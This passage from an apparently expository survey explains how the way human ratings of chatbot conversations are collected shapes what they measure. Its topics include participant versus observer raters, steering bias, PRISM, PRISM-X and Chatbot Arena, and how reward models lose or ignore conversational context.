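Perspective and expertise can vary independently, but the studies described here cover only some of the combinations. Cho and colleagues compared participants with observers and gave neither group special training. Chi and colleagues compared lay observers with trained ones. Garg and colleagues compared users with reviewers and a language model, so perspective, expertise and the replies all changed at once. None of these studies included an expert who rated her own conversation, like the pharmacist with a headache.

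A researcher could separate the effects of expertise and perspective by asking the user, several lay observers and several expert observers the same question about the same response. Suppose the user gives the ibuprofen answer 85 out of 100, lay observers give it 80, and pharmacists give it 20. The user and the lay observers differ by 5 points, while the lay observers and the pharmacists differ by 60, so expertise accounts for most of the disagreement between the user and the pharmacists. If the lay observers had given it 25, perspective would have accounted for most of the disagreement.

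The researcher could then show the user the pharmacists' reasons, show the pharmacists her account of her circumstances, and ask everyone to rate the answer again. She might lower her score after learning about the interaction, and the pharmacists might raise theirs after learning that her doctor stopped the warfarin last week. Any remaining disagreement would be about something other than missing facts, such as whether a brief answer is worth the risk of leaving out a rare side effect.

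People may also defer to an expert without following the reasons. The researcher could measure this by telling some users only that a pharmacist disagreed and comparing how far their scores moved.

### Which questions each kind of rater can answer

Neither perspective is better for every question, so a developer should first decide what a rating needs to measure.

| Question | Participant | Lay observer | Expert observer |
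|---|---|---|---|
| Was this the kind of help the user wanted? | Best placed to say | Only if she stated her aim | Only if she stated her aim |
| Did the conversation change her mood or attitude? | Can report it, but may exaggerate or misremember | Sees only what she wrote | Sees only what she wrote |
| Was the response specific and fair? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the information correct and safe for her? | Only if she knows the subject or can check it | Only if they can check it | Usually, if they know her circumstances |
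| Did the response endorse a doubtful view? | May not notice, especially if the view is her own | Often misses it | More likely to notice, though experts disagree |
| Would most users like the response? | Speaks for one user | Several together give a rough estimate | Not necessarily typical of users |

The entries for participants on endorsement and for expert observers on mood and attitude are inferences, because none of these studies tested them directly. It is also uncertain whether several lay observers can estimate what most users would like. The caregiver study shows how such an estimate can fail when observers read isolated replies.

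A developer collecting ratings of the ibuprofen answer could ask the user whether it was clear and as detailed as she wanted, and ask a pharmacist whether it was safe. The pharmacist would need the part of the history that mentions warfarin and any relevant facts the user left out. A thumbs-up alone may mean that the user found the answer clear, found it reassuring, or believed it was correct, and a reward model trained on that rating cannot distinguish these reasons.

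## When the rater also steers the conversation

The user who asked about ibuprofen wrote the question as well as judging the answer. She would have written the next message too, perhaps to ask what to do if the headache lasted or to mention her warfarin. *Steering* means choosing the messages, and sometimes the responses, that determine how a conversation continues. A participant who steers therefore rates responses in situations she helped to create. If one model gets higher ratings than another, the reason may be better responses or easier conversations.

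### How steering ties ratings to histories

At the first turn, the history is just the user's opening message, so it depends on her but not on the model. She reads the response, rates it and writes another message, which depends on her needs, her patience and what the model has just told her. From the second turn on, the history therefore depends on both the user and the model.

If a researcher assigned histories to models at random, a difference between the models' average ratings would come from their responses, apart from chance. With steering, it can also come from the histories. Suppose users give model X an average score of 80 on easy questions and 60 on hard ones, and give model Y 75 and 50. X is better on both. But people who get a good first answer from X go on to ask it harder things, so 70% of its questions are hard. Y's users give up on hard questions sooner, and only 20% of its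 questions are hard. The averages are

X: 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 60 = 66

Y: 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 50 = 70

and Y looks better by four points. Statisticians call this kind of reversal *Simpson's paradox*.

The four points can be split into a part due to the responses and a part due to the histories. Write P_X(*h*) for the share of X's ratings that come from histories of type *h*, and s_X(*h*) for X's average score on them, and likewise for Y. Then

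average of X − average of Y = Σ P_X(*h*) [s_X(*h*) − s_Y(*h*)] + Σ [P_X(*h*) − P_Y(*h*)] s_Y(*h*)

The first sum compares the models on the same kinds of question and equals 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 10 = 8.5 points in X's favour. The second sum measures how much harder X's questions were and equals −0.5 × 75 + 0.5 × 50 = −12.5 points. The total is −4 points. Collecting more ratings in the same way would only make this total more precise.

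Asking raters to choose between two responses to the same history *h* avoids this error, but steering still determines which histories are included. If raters prefer A to B 70% of the time on easy questions and 40% of the time on hard ones, they prefer A in 61% of all choices when 30% of the questions are hard, and in 49% when 70% of the questions are hard.

Differences between conversation histories can also reflect a model's performance. If model Y misreads the opening question and the user has to clear up the confusion, her second question is hard because of Y. Removing that difficulty from the comparison would hide Y's fault. A developer therefore has to decide whether to compare single responses to the same history or whole conversations, including any trouble the model caused.

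### Four ways of continuing the conversation

Anthropic's 2022 data came from workers who saw two responses at each turn, picked one and continued the conversation from it. They picked the more helpful response in the helpfulness conversations and the more harmful one in the red-teaming conversations, where they tried to make the model produce something harmful.

Workers compare two responses to the same *h*, but their choices also affect which histories appear in the data. Suppose half of all responses are good and workers always recognise them. If workers pick the better response each time, 42% of histories contain only good responses after three turns, compared with 12.5% if they pick at random. If they pick the worse response each time, the figure is under 2%. Helpfulness data collected this way contain relatively few cases of a model recovering from its own mistake, and the red-teaming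 data contain few harmful requests that follow a series of good responses.

In PRISM, participants scored responses to their opening message from up to four models, drawn at random from 21. The highest-scoring model continued the conversation, and at each later turn the participant scored two of its responses. Conversations averaged 3.4 turns. The opening scores allow a fair comparison between models because the models were chosen at random. The later scores are for two responses from the same model, and Kirk and colleagues found that these were more alike than the opening responses and received closer scores.

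Keeping the top-scoring model could also lead a researcher who compares its opening score with its later ones to conclude wrongly that it gets worse as conversations go on. Suppose four responses are equally good, but their scores vary at random with a standard deviation of 15 points. The highest score will be about 15 points above average by luck. The winning model's later scores will then tend to fall by about 15 points, even if its responses are as good as before.

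Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors compare two anonymous models. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the visitor writes a message, reads both responses, can continue the conversation, and then votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site picks the models and reveals their names only after the vote. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the site has collected over 3 million votes and converts them into model ratings with methods such as the Bradley–Terry model.

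If the visitor votes after one message, both models have answered the same *h*. If she continues, both receive her next message, but each model's history also contains its own earlier response. "Can you expand on your second point?" may make sense after one response and not after the other. She also decides when to vote. Visitors who see a clear winner have little reason to continue, so close contests may be overrepresented in longer conversations. The site also changes how often it selects each model as models are added and removed, so two models' votes may come from different months and different questions.

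In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the original PRISM participants for a different procedure. Each participant wrote an opening message, saw responses from four models and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four models in separate panels for at least two minutes, and could write different messages to each, before ranking and rating them. The first choice did not eliminate any model, so participants could change their minds. Each person did this once in each of four subject areas.

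| Procedure | What continues after a rating | What it compares well | What it cannot compare directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | The response the worker picked | Two responses to the same *h*, at every turn | How the conversation would have gone from the other response |
| PRISM | The model with the top opening score | Up to four models on one opening message, then two responses from one model | Different models after the first turn |
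| Chatbot Arena | Both models, with the same new message from the visitor | Two models on one opening message, or two whole conversations | Single responses after the first turn |
| PRISM-X | All four models, each in its own conversation | Four models on one opening message, or four whole conversations | Single responses after the first turn |

### Who raises which topics

PRISM shows how much the first message depends on who is writing. Kirk and colleagues asked each participant for two conversations about anything, two about something that mattered to them or reflected their values, and two about something controversial. Participants chose their own topics within those limits. Software grouped 70% of the opening messages from the 8,011 conversations into 22 topics and left the rest unassigned.

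The instructions strongly influenced which topics people raised. People who were asked to discuss something controversial often raised abortion or the Israel–Palestine conflict, while those free to discuss anything more often asked about recipes, travel or popular culture. Topics also varied with personal characteristics. Women and non-binary participants discussed gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people, and people born in the United States asked about abortion more than people from any other region. After accounting for the instructions, 11% of the estimated links between characteristics and topics were significant at the 1% level, far more than the 1% expected by chance.

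This is only a tendency. Kirk and colleagues found that 84% of small groups of very similar messages were at least as demographically mixed as expected from random sampling. Seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked in effect whether God exists, and the study found that people's preferences still differed when they had asked the same thing.

The mix of topics affects which model comes out ahead. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, ranked high in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, and Claude 2 did the opposite. To keep this from distorting the overall ranking, Kirk and colleagues used 6,669 conversations from participants who had held equal numbers of each type. OpenAI's GPT models still ranked significantly lower than when Kirk and colleagues applied the same method to Chatbot Arena votes. Arena visitors asked more about coding and other practical tasks, which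 may explain part of the difference. But the two groups of raters also differed, and PRISM's models had instructions to keep their responses under 50 words.

A person's choice of topic may also explain why her general views predict her ratings poorly. Before the conversations, participants scored how important they found it for a model to be factual, creative, safe and so on. After each conversation, they scored how well their top-rated model had done on the same qualities and how much each quality had influenced their choice. The two sets of scores from after the conversations were strongly correlated with each other, except for safety, but only weakly correlated with their earlier scores.

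Someone who values creativity may ask a question where creativity hardly matters. The weak correlation also has a statistical cause. Participants gave factuality, fluency and helpfulness average importance scores of 86 to 89 out of 100, and the later scores also clustered near the top, partly because each person was scoring the model they had liked best. When most scores are close together, even a real relationship produces a low correlation. The result is therefore weak evidence that people misreport what they want. Of the participants who returned for PRISM-X two years later, 92% agreed that their original written principles for AI behaviour still reflected their preferences, although 47% edited the text when invited to.

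### First choices and later rankings

PRISM-X tests whether a longer conversation changes which model people prefer. One of the four models was the unmodified Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. A second was trained further on all participants' pooled PRISM ratings. A third was also trained on each person's own ratings. The fourth received a description of the person in its instructions, with no further training. The table shows the odds of each model being a person's favourite, relative to the unmodified model.

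| Model | Chosen after the first response | Odds ratio, first response | Odds ratio, ranked first after the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on pooled and personal ratings | 31.8% | 1.46 | 1.70 |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% | 1.31 | 1.60 |
| Unmodified | 22.0% | 1 | 1 |
| Given a description of the person | 17.7% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The order of the four models stayed the same, so the opening choice would have been enough for a developer who only wanted to rank them. But all four were Llama models, and three used the same small version or started from it, except that some users' described-person model was larger. Models that differ more in how well they retain earlier messages might change rank after several turns.

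The two trained models' leads appear to have grown during the conversation, but the estimates are too uncertain to establish this. For the model with personal ratings, the 95% interval is 1.30 to 1.65 for the first response and 1.51 to 1.92 for the later ranking. A longer conversation gives people more evidence, which could make a real preference clearer. Participants may also have stood by a favourite they had already named. Kirk and colleagues could have tested for this second effect by letting a random half of participants skip the opening choice.

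An unchanged order is also weak evidence that individuals kept their favourites. If everyone had picked again at random in the same proportions, the order would be identical, but only about 26% would have picked the same model twice. Kirk and colleagues compared how often different measures gave the same person the same favourite. Ratings and willingness to pay for a subscription agreed most often, at 72.3%, so the opening choice and the final ranking presumably disagreed in at least 27.7% of cases.

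Much of that disagreement may come from inconsistency in people's judgements rather than from the conversation. After the conversations, participants ranked the models and rated them from 0 to 100. Their top-rated model was also their top-ranked one in only 68.8% of trials, although they gave both judgements within minutes of each other and about the same transcripts. Some changes between the first response and the final ranking must also reflect this inconsistency.

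Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's profile and four transcripts and asked it to rank the models as that person would. It identified the person's favourite in 40.1% of trials, compared with 25% for guessing and a benchmark of 68.8% for participants' own consistency. GPT-4o's result was therefore about a third of the way from guessing to the benchmark.

This does not mean that two thirds of a participant's judgement is missing from the transcript, because GPT-4o's rankings were affected by reading order. It ranked the conversation it read first top in 33.8% of trials and the last one top in only 15.0%, even though the order was random. A careful human reader might have done better, but the study did not include one. The benchmark is also easier than a true repeat test because people could remember the ranking they had just given. They would probably be less consistent after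 a few days.

GPT-4o got most individuals' favourites wrong but estimated the four models' overall popularity closely, though it swapped the order of the two trained models at the top. Errors about individuals can cancel out in a group average, so a simulator may be adequate for finding large differences between models and still predict one user's preferences poorly.

GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 32.3% when it held its own conversations with the models instead of reading the participant's. Starting from the participant's opening message did not clearly improve accuracy. This suggests that the later messages matter, but GPT-4o also became more biased by the order of the models in these conversations, ranking the first model top 44.9% of the time and the last model top 7.2% of the time.

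### Length and errors after the first turn

Longer responses tend to receive better ratings, but when the rater steers the conversation, she can also make it longer because she likes the model. If she enjoys talking to it, she writes more messages and the model produces more text. A correlation between total length and ratings therefore cannot show whether length improved the ratings.

The first response's length is a better predictor to study because the model produces that response before the user can react. In PRISM-X, each additional 100 characters in the first response was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being chosen. The trained models' first responses averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the unmodified model. That 49-character difference predicts an odds ratio of about 1.25, so length could account for much of the trained models' advantage. When Kirk and colleagues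 adjusted for length, the odds ratio fell from 1.46 to 1.14 for the model trained with personal ratings and from 1.31 to 1.02 for the one trained with pooled ratings only.

The adjustment does not prove that people chose responses for their length, because nobody assigned lengths at random and a longer answer may contain more useful detail. Using the first turn rules out the user's reactions as an explanation, but not the extra detail.

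Technical failures in the same study show the problem that arises after the first turn. Sometimes a model returned an error message, usually because no processor was available. A failure on the first turn lowered the conversation's rating by 55.8 points, and adjusting for the conversation's length changed that estimate only slightly, to 51.1. A later failure lowered the rating by 8.5 points, but the same adjustment nearly doubled that estimate, to 16.4.

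Long conversations have more turns on which something can fail, and conversations with a later failure contained about 1.85 more user messages. If people talk longest to the models they like, later failures happen more often to well-liked models, which makes the failures seem to lower ratings less than they do. Adjusting for conversation length doesn't give the true effect either, because a failure may lead the user to stop talking, and the adjustment then removes part of the failure's effect.

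When one model failed on the first turn, ratings of each working model in the same trial rose by about 1.7 points. The increase is small, but it fits the contrast effect described earlier and shows that ratings of four separate conversations are not independent when one person compares them.

### Effort, leading questions and ownership

A user who has spent an hour explaining her problem may rate the answer higher to justify the effort, or lower because she expected more in return. PRISM-X recorded signs of effort: how many messages and characters each person wrote to each model, and which model they answered first. On average, people wrote 0.10 more messages to the model trained on personal ratings than to the unmodified one (on a base of about 2.9) and 13 more characters (on a base of about 180).

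These signs agreed with people's stated favourites in only about 30% to 39% of cases, not far above the 25% expected by chance. People had to talk to every model enough to form an opinion, which probably evened out their effort. A user may also write more because she likes a model or because she has to correct it. None of this shows whether effort itself changes ratings. A researcher could test that by randomly assigning people to write either two or six messages before rating the same final response.

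Users can also influence what they later rate by asking leading questions, such as "I was right to leave, wasn't I?" A model that agrees may earn a high rating for an answer the user supplied. Kirk and colleagues had a language model score both sides of the conversation for sycophancy on a scale from 1 to 10. For users, sycophancy included fishing for approval. A one-point increase in the user's score predicted a 0.15-point increase in the model's score on the next turn, while a one-point increase in the model's score predicted a 0.06-point increase in the user's.

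The analysis accounted for each side's own previous score, but a topic that encourages agreement could still raise both scores. The average effect must also be small, since 90% of users scored the minimum. However, the average doesn't show the effect for the few users who ask leading questions, and their ratings may need the most care. Sending the same leading question to several models makes the comparison fair to them, but it is still not a good test of honesty because the model that agrees may win.

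*Ownership*, here meaning a rater's attachment to a conversation or response because she helped bring it about, is harder to measure. People in Wu's experiment usually did not notice when Wu swapped their chosen response for the rejected one, which is evidence against a strong attachment to a chosen text, at least when the choice is recent. In PRISM, any attachment to the winning model would probably cause a level shift, raising the scores of both later responses, since both came from that model.

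In PRISM-X, people picked the same response as their favourite and as the most personalised in 79.4% of trials. Yet they found a model trained only on pooled ratings, with no information about them, almost as personalised as one trained on their own ratings. The odds ratios relative to the unmodified model were 1.51 and 1.62, and the difference was not significant. People may therefore feel that a response is "for me" partly because they like it. To isolate the effect of ownership, researchers could give some people a message they had written themselves and others an equally relevant message from someone else, then have both groups rate the same responses.

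### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to compare models on a *common first turn*, where each model answers the same opening message. This takes little effort and removes the model's influence on the conversation history. A developer who uses only this method cannot tell whether a model remembers a constraint, repairs a misunderstanding or repeats itself in the later turns that many users depend on.

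With *random continuation*, the conversation continues from a response chosen at random. This produces good and bad histories in known proportions, so the developer can measure how models recover from mistakes. But the user sometimes has to continue from an answer she rejected, which may annoy her or even put her at risk if the answer was dangerous medical advice.

As a compromise, the developer can continue the conversation from the preferred response 80% of the time and from the rejected one 20% of the time. To estimate what would have happened with equal chances, the developer gives conversations that continued from the preferred response a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and those that continued from the rejected one a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The unequal weights make the estimate less precise, so a thousand conversations would be about as informative as 640 with equal weights, or about 260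 if responses were chosen this way at three turns.

PRISM already includes some conversations in which chance decided which model the participant kept talking to. When models tied for the top score in the opening turn, PRISM's designers broke the tie at random. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) re-analyzed 7,990 opening turns and found such ties in 482. Researchers could compare what happened next in these conversations, though people who give two responses the same score may see less difference between them than usual.

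In *re-rating by others*, observers judge the stored responses, which keeps the effort and attachment of the person who steered the conversation from affecting the ratings. However, observers' knowledge is limited. The participants also still created the conversation histories, so the average ratings of X and Y can still be misleading.

With *replayed histories*, every model answers the latest message in the same stored conversation. This allows a fair comparison at the fifth turn as well as the first. But the earlier responses may come from a different model, and a model may handle another's mistakes differently from its own. The user was also reacting to those earlier responses, so if all the stored conversations came from X, they would contain the misunderstandings X tends to cause and none of those Y causes. Drawing equally from both models' conversations would reduce this bias, but a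 model would still get no credit for avoiding misunderstandings.

With *weighting*, people steer freely and the researcher corrects the averages afterwards. In the example, equal weights for easy and hard questions give X an average of 70 and Y 62.5, so X leads by 7.5 points. This works only if each model has enough conversations of each type. If Y had answered just ten hard questions, those ten ratings would determine half its average. The researcher also needs a sound way to label questions as easy or hard without using the model's response. Otherwise, weighting could hide the faults of a model that makes questions harder.

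These methods answer different questions, so a developer would benefit from combining them. She could compare all models on the same first turn, let most conversations continue freely, and replay a sample of the later conversation histories to every model. The free conversations would show how people use the models, and the replays would help explain why one model's ratings are higher.

### Why let people steer

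Letting users steer the conversation has an important advantage over fixed prompts because users bring needs and follow-up questions nobody thought to include. In PRISM-X, people raised UK immigration, abortion and news events from after GPT-4o's training. When GPT-4o simulated the same people, it drifted towards general policy debates such as universal basic income and remote work. Its messages also resembled each other more than people's messages did, especially in conversations about emotional wellbeing. Kirk and colleagues note that they used a fairly simple simulation, so newer methods may do better.

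Real users' messages were also more natural and informal than simulated ones, averaging 7.28 on a 10-point scale compared with 2.27. A model that does well with polished, complete questions may do poorly with incomplete or misspelled ones. A fixed prompt set also cannot include users' reactions to the model's new answers, because the prompts predate those answers.

Red teaming depends even more on this freedom. A worker who notices hesitation in a model's response can press that point on the next turn and find failures that a list of prepared requests would miss. The resulting conversations are meant to find such failures, and they give a poor estimate of how often ordinary users meet harmful responses.

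First-turn comparisons can still be good when raters choose their own questions. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) analysed over 240,000 votes and concluded that visitors' questions were diverse enough to separate strong models from weak ones. They also found that visitors' votes agreed well with those of expert raters. This supports the votes as a broad measure, but does not establish that experts would agree with visitors about specialised subjects such as medical safety.

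Whether steering is a problem depends on what the developer wants to know. X's average of 66, which includes the hard questions, is the right measure of how satisfied its users are with their conversations. It misleads her only if she compares it with Y's 70 to decide which model answers better.

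## What a reward model learns when part of the context is missing

A user decides how much of her situation to type into a conversation, and a reward model can learn only from the part she types. The function r(*h*, *y*) takes the whole written history as input, not just the last message, so a reward model could score the ibuprofen answer high in one conversation and low in another where the user has mentioned warfarin.

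A reward model can miss the effect of context for three reasons. The developer may have cut the history from the training data, for example by storing only the last question and the two answers. The data may include the history, but the trained model's scores hardly depend on it. Or nobody wrote down what mattered, as when the user never mentioned taking warfarin or the rater preferred the short answer because she was in a hurry. Restoring the full text helps only in the first case. In the second, the model already has the remark about warfarin but scores both answers as if it weren't there, and in the third, the full text doesn't contain the missing fact.

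### Pooling two kinds of conversation

In the earlier example, raters chose the short answer A over the long answer B with probability 0.82 after a smooth conversation and 0.12 after the user had said she was a beginner. If the two histories are equally common, raters choose A in 47% of pairs overall. When the data don't record which history came before each choice, the reward model fits these pairs best by scoring A about 0.13 logits below B.

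Each group had a clear preference, by 1.5 logits in one direction and 2 in the other, although a gap as small as −0.13 normally means that raters can barely separate two responses. Collecting more pairs would only make the estimate of −0.13 more precise. Checking the model against new pairs from the same source would not expose the problem either, because the model correctly predicts that raters will choose A 47% of the time.

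When a developer trains a language model on these scores, the training pushes it slightly towards B in every conversation. If the model always gave B, raters would prefer its answer to the alternative in 53% of cases. If it gave B to beginners and A to everyone else, they would prefer its answer in 85%. When one history is more common, it has more influence on the scores. If 80% of conversations were smooth, raters would choose A in 68% of the pooled pairs, and training would push the model towards giving beginners A, which suits them worse.

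The pairs look the same whether the developer deleted the beginner's remark or the user never made it. But the two problems are not equally easy for a developer to fix, so it matters how much history the usual datasets contain. *MUSIC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that widely used preference datasets consist mostly of single-turn pairs, or of longer conversations in which only the last response differs. The paper's own training data also excluded every conversation longer than 2,048 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Dropping a conversation is less harmful than cutting off its beginning, because it doesn't mix contradictory choices under one question, but it leaves the reward model with no long histories to learn from.

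### Hidden context and Borda count

*Hidden context* is anything that affected the rater's judgement but is missing from the data the reward model sees. The term comes from *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), which uses it for more than deleted text. The rater's identity is hidden context if the developer pools many people's choices without names. The term also covers the day of the week, a momentary lapse of attention, and the raters' instructions if some had to pick the more helpful response and others the less harmful one.

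They proved what ordinary Bradley–Terry training does with such data. It ranks responses by their *Borda count*, a rule from the theory of voting. The Borda count of a response is the average probability that raters prefer it to a response drawn at random from the candidates:

BC(A) = (1/*n*) Σ P(A preferred to *y*)

The sum covers all *n* candidates, and a comparison of A with itself counts as one half. Three answers to the ibuprofen question illustrate this, with the scores careful raters would give after reading the full conversation.

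| Response | History without warfarin | History with warfarin |
|---|---|---|
| A: the dose only | 80 | 0 |
| B: the dose and a warning about blood thinners | 75 | 90 |
| C: no dose, advice to ask a pharmacist | 30 | 70 |

Suppose 80% of the conversations don't mention warfarin, the developer has deleted the histories, and raters always choose the response they would score higher. They prefer A to B in 80% of comparisons, A to C in 80%, and B to C every time. The Borda counts are 0.70 for A, 0.57 for B and 0.23 for C, so the reward model ranks the dangerous answer first, even though B has the higher average score, 78 to A's 64. A choice records which response won but not by how much, so A's five-point advantage for most users outweighs its 90-point disadvantage for the rest.

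Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a similar case, a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on customers' choices teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which is slightly more convenient for most of them but seriously harms the students who need it.

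Borda count can rank responses differently from majority rule. If only 60% of the conversations lack warfarin, raters still prefer A to B in 60% of direct comparisons, but the counts are now 0.57 for A and 0.63 for B. B overtakes A because it always beats C. Without C, A would rank first whenever more than half of the conversations lacked warfarin, but including C, which no rater puts first, raises that threshold to two thirds.

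This also gives raters a reason to lie. If everyone who saw a history without warfarin claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would fall from 0.63 to 0.43, and their real favourite, A, would come first.

If hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average score, so ordinary inconsistency in raters is mostly harmless given enough data. But when a hidden fact helps one response and hurts another, no method can always recover the ranking by average score from choices alone, even with unlimited data. Asking raters for scores avoids this problem because the average reflects how much the minority loses.

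The Borda theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons between all candidates, and a reward model flexible enough to give any response any score. Real datasets often have only two responses to each history, in which case the Borda count reduces to a majority vote, as in the pooling example.

### Learning a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed that a reward model should output a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. In one version of their *distributional preference learning*, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. When a rater prefers A to B, the loss is

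−log Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second version, called categorical, outputs a probability for each of several fixed score levels. In the ibuprofen example, the answer that gives only the dose should get a wide spread, because raters love it or reject it depending on something the model can't see.

The method also measures how much hidden context a dataset contains. The share of the variation in scores that the visible text explains is

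r² = variance of μ / (variance of μ + average σ²)

where the variance and the average are taken over responses. They tested this on Anthropic's dialogue data, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. With the mean-and-deviation version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness half and 0.77 on the harmlessness half, but 0.53 when they combined the halves and hid which instruction each rater had followed. For the categorical version the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected the hidden instruction. But a value of 0.53 meant a mixed dataset under one version and an unmixed one under the other, so a developer needs a comparable dataset to interpret the number.

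To use the spread, a developer can rank responses by a low estimate of their score instead of the average. The next test used jailbreak prompts, which are worded to get around a model's safety training. Each prompt had one safe and one harmful response. The reward models in the table were trained on both halves of the data.

| Reward model | Ranked the harmful response higher | Accuracy at predicting helpfulness choices |
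|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation, ranked by average | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and deviation, ranked by low estimate | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ranked by average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, ranked by low estimate | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Both versions that learned a spread ranked the harmful response higher more often than the ordinary model did, until caution was added. Caution works here because one of the two responses is safe under either instruction. It would also favour the ibuprofen answer with the warning, which does well in both kinds of conversation. It would not help choose between the short and long answers in the pooling example, since each is bad for half the users. A wide spread shows that something is missing, but not what it is or which user needs which answer.

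### Finding the context and judging within it

Pitis and colleagues therefore proposed making the context explicit. A system first works out what situation the user is in and then judges the responses for that situation. Let Δ be A's true lead over B and Δ̂ the reward model's estimate of it. Let *c* be the real context and *ĉ* the one the model assumes. The model's error then has an upper limit with two parts:

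|Δ(*c*) − Δ̂(*ĉ*)| ≤ |Δ(*c*) − Δ̂(*c*)| + |Δ̂(*c*) − Δ̂(*ĉ*)|

The first part is the error the model would make if it were given the context. The second is how much its estimate changes when it is based on the wrong context. Say the user is a beginner, so A's true lead is −2. A reward model given this information would estimate −1.8. Without it, the model gives its estimate for an ordinary user, 1.2. The total error is 3.2, of which 0.2 comes from inaccurate scoring and 3.0 from using the wrong context. Pitis and colleagues also give a version for several possible contexts, weighted by their probabilities. They suggest that if models predict preferences well when given the context, annotators may be more useful describing contexts than ranking more responses.

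The dataset of constructed reversals described earlier, called RPR, was used to test judgement within a context. Each context is either a criterion, such as a formal tone, or a scenario that explains why the user is asking. Because of the reversals, a model that sees no context gets about 50% right. People agreed with the dataset's labels on 97% of a sample of criteria and 95% of a sample of scenarios.

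They also took 1,000 votes from Chatbot Arena and added an instruction to give poor responses higher ratings. A model that followed the instruction would mostly disagree with the voters, so lower figures are better in the last column.

| Model (2024) | Correct, given a criterion | Correct, given a scenario | Agreement with voters when told to reward bad responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM, 13B | 87.6% | 77.3% | 71.9% |
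| Mistral reward model, 7B | 86.7% | 74.9% | 64.8% |
| The same Mistral model after training on context | 98.5% | 96.2% | 51.8% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 70B | 92.5% | 81.1% | 35.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% | 39.3% |

Reward models from 2024 could thus use a context that stated the relevant difference between two responses. They did worse when they had to infer from a scenario what the user would want, and an ordinary conversation history is more like a scenario than a stated criterion. The instruction to reward bad responses also had little effect on UltraRM. Its agreement with voters fell from 77.1% to 71.9%, whereas following the instruction fully would have lowered it to about 23%.

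Training on RPR raised the Mistral model's accuracy on scenarios by 21 points. The same generator produced the training and test items, which inflates this result. On a separate dataset by other researchers, the same training raised accuracy from 67.9% to 78.7%.

Finding the right context was harder. When GPT-4 guessed a context from the question and the two responses, the trained model's agreement with Chatbot Arena voters rose only from 77.2% to 78.1%. When GPT-4 also saw which response the voter had picked, agreement reached 90.9%, but a context written with that information can reveal the voter's choice to the model.

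A user's past choices are a fairer source of the missing context. Pitis and colleagues invented five user profiles, had GPT-4 Turbo choose responses as each user would, and tried to reconstruct the profiles from some of those choices. The trained model predicted 52.8% of new choices without a profile, 63.7% with one reconstructed from two past choices, 76.2% with one reconstructed from 32, and 80.3% with the true profile. Real users' profiles would probably be harder to reconstruct, because people contradict themselves more than a language model does.

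*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) reports a less optimistic result about past choices. In its theory and in experiments with simulated raters, choices alone were not enough for a model to adapt to a kind of rater that was absent from its training. Adding the time each rater took to decide solved this problem. The two results are compatible, because GPT-4 could read the chosen texts and describe a plausible person, whereas the simulated raters were only sets of numerical weights. Decision time is also an example of hidden context that is very easy to record.

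### Histories that hardly change the score

A reward model can do well on its training data without using the conversation history. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, attribute this to the data. A given pair of responses usually appears only once, after one prompt, so the model can lower its loss by learning which kind of text people tend to like. It is not penalised for preferring the same response after a different prompt, because the data doesn't include that case.

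Researchers tested a public reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, by scoring pairs of responses from its training data after replacing each prompt with others chosen at random. The gap between the two responses' scores stayed centred on its original value. This is not always a mistake, because a person might also still prefer the better-written response if neither had anything to do with the new prompt. But if replacing the entire prompt hardly changes the gap, a remark about warfarin three messages earlier is unlikely to change it much.

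Mao and colleagues split each gap into a constant part, which is the same for all prompts, and a part that depends on the prompt. They choose the constant part so that subtracting it leaves neither response favoured on average across prompts. If the gaps between answers A and B are 1.5 and −2 after two equally likely histories, the constant part is −0.25, which leaves 1.75 after one history and −1.75 after the other. For the model trained on pooled choices, the gap is −0.13 after either history, so all of it is constant. Mao and colleagues then train mainly on pairs with a small constant part, and report better accuracy on new prompts. Datasets like RPR address the same problem more directly, because the same two responses appear under two contexts with opposite labels, so a model that ignores the context must get one of them wrong.

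Other models show the same tendency. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) found that on reasoning problems, reward models' scores depended more on whether a solution was internally coherent than on whether it answered the question. *Omni-Reward* (2025) gave language-model judges explicit criteria that sometimes agreed with the judge's default choice and sometimes conflicted with it. When they conflicted, accuracy was 26.32% lower for GPT-4o-mini and 18.50% lower for Claude 3.5 Sonnet than when they agreed.

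A model may also use a user's history for something other than inferring the user's taste. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, studied reward models that receive a user's past choices as input. They swapped the labels "chosen" and "rejected" in those choices, so the input described a person with the opposite taste. Only 14% of the models' correct predictions changed. Some predictions should have stayed the same, because some responses are better for almost anyone, but a model that had learned the user's taste would surely have changed more of its predictions.

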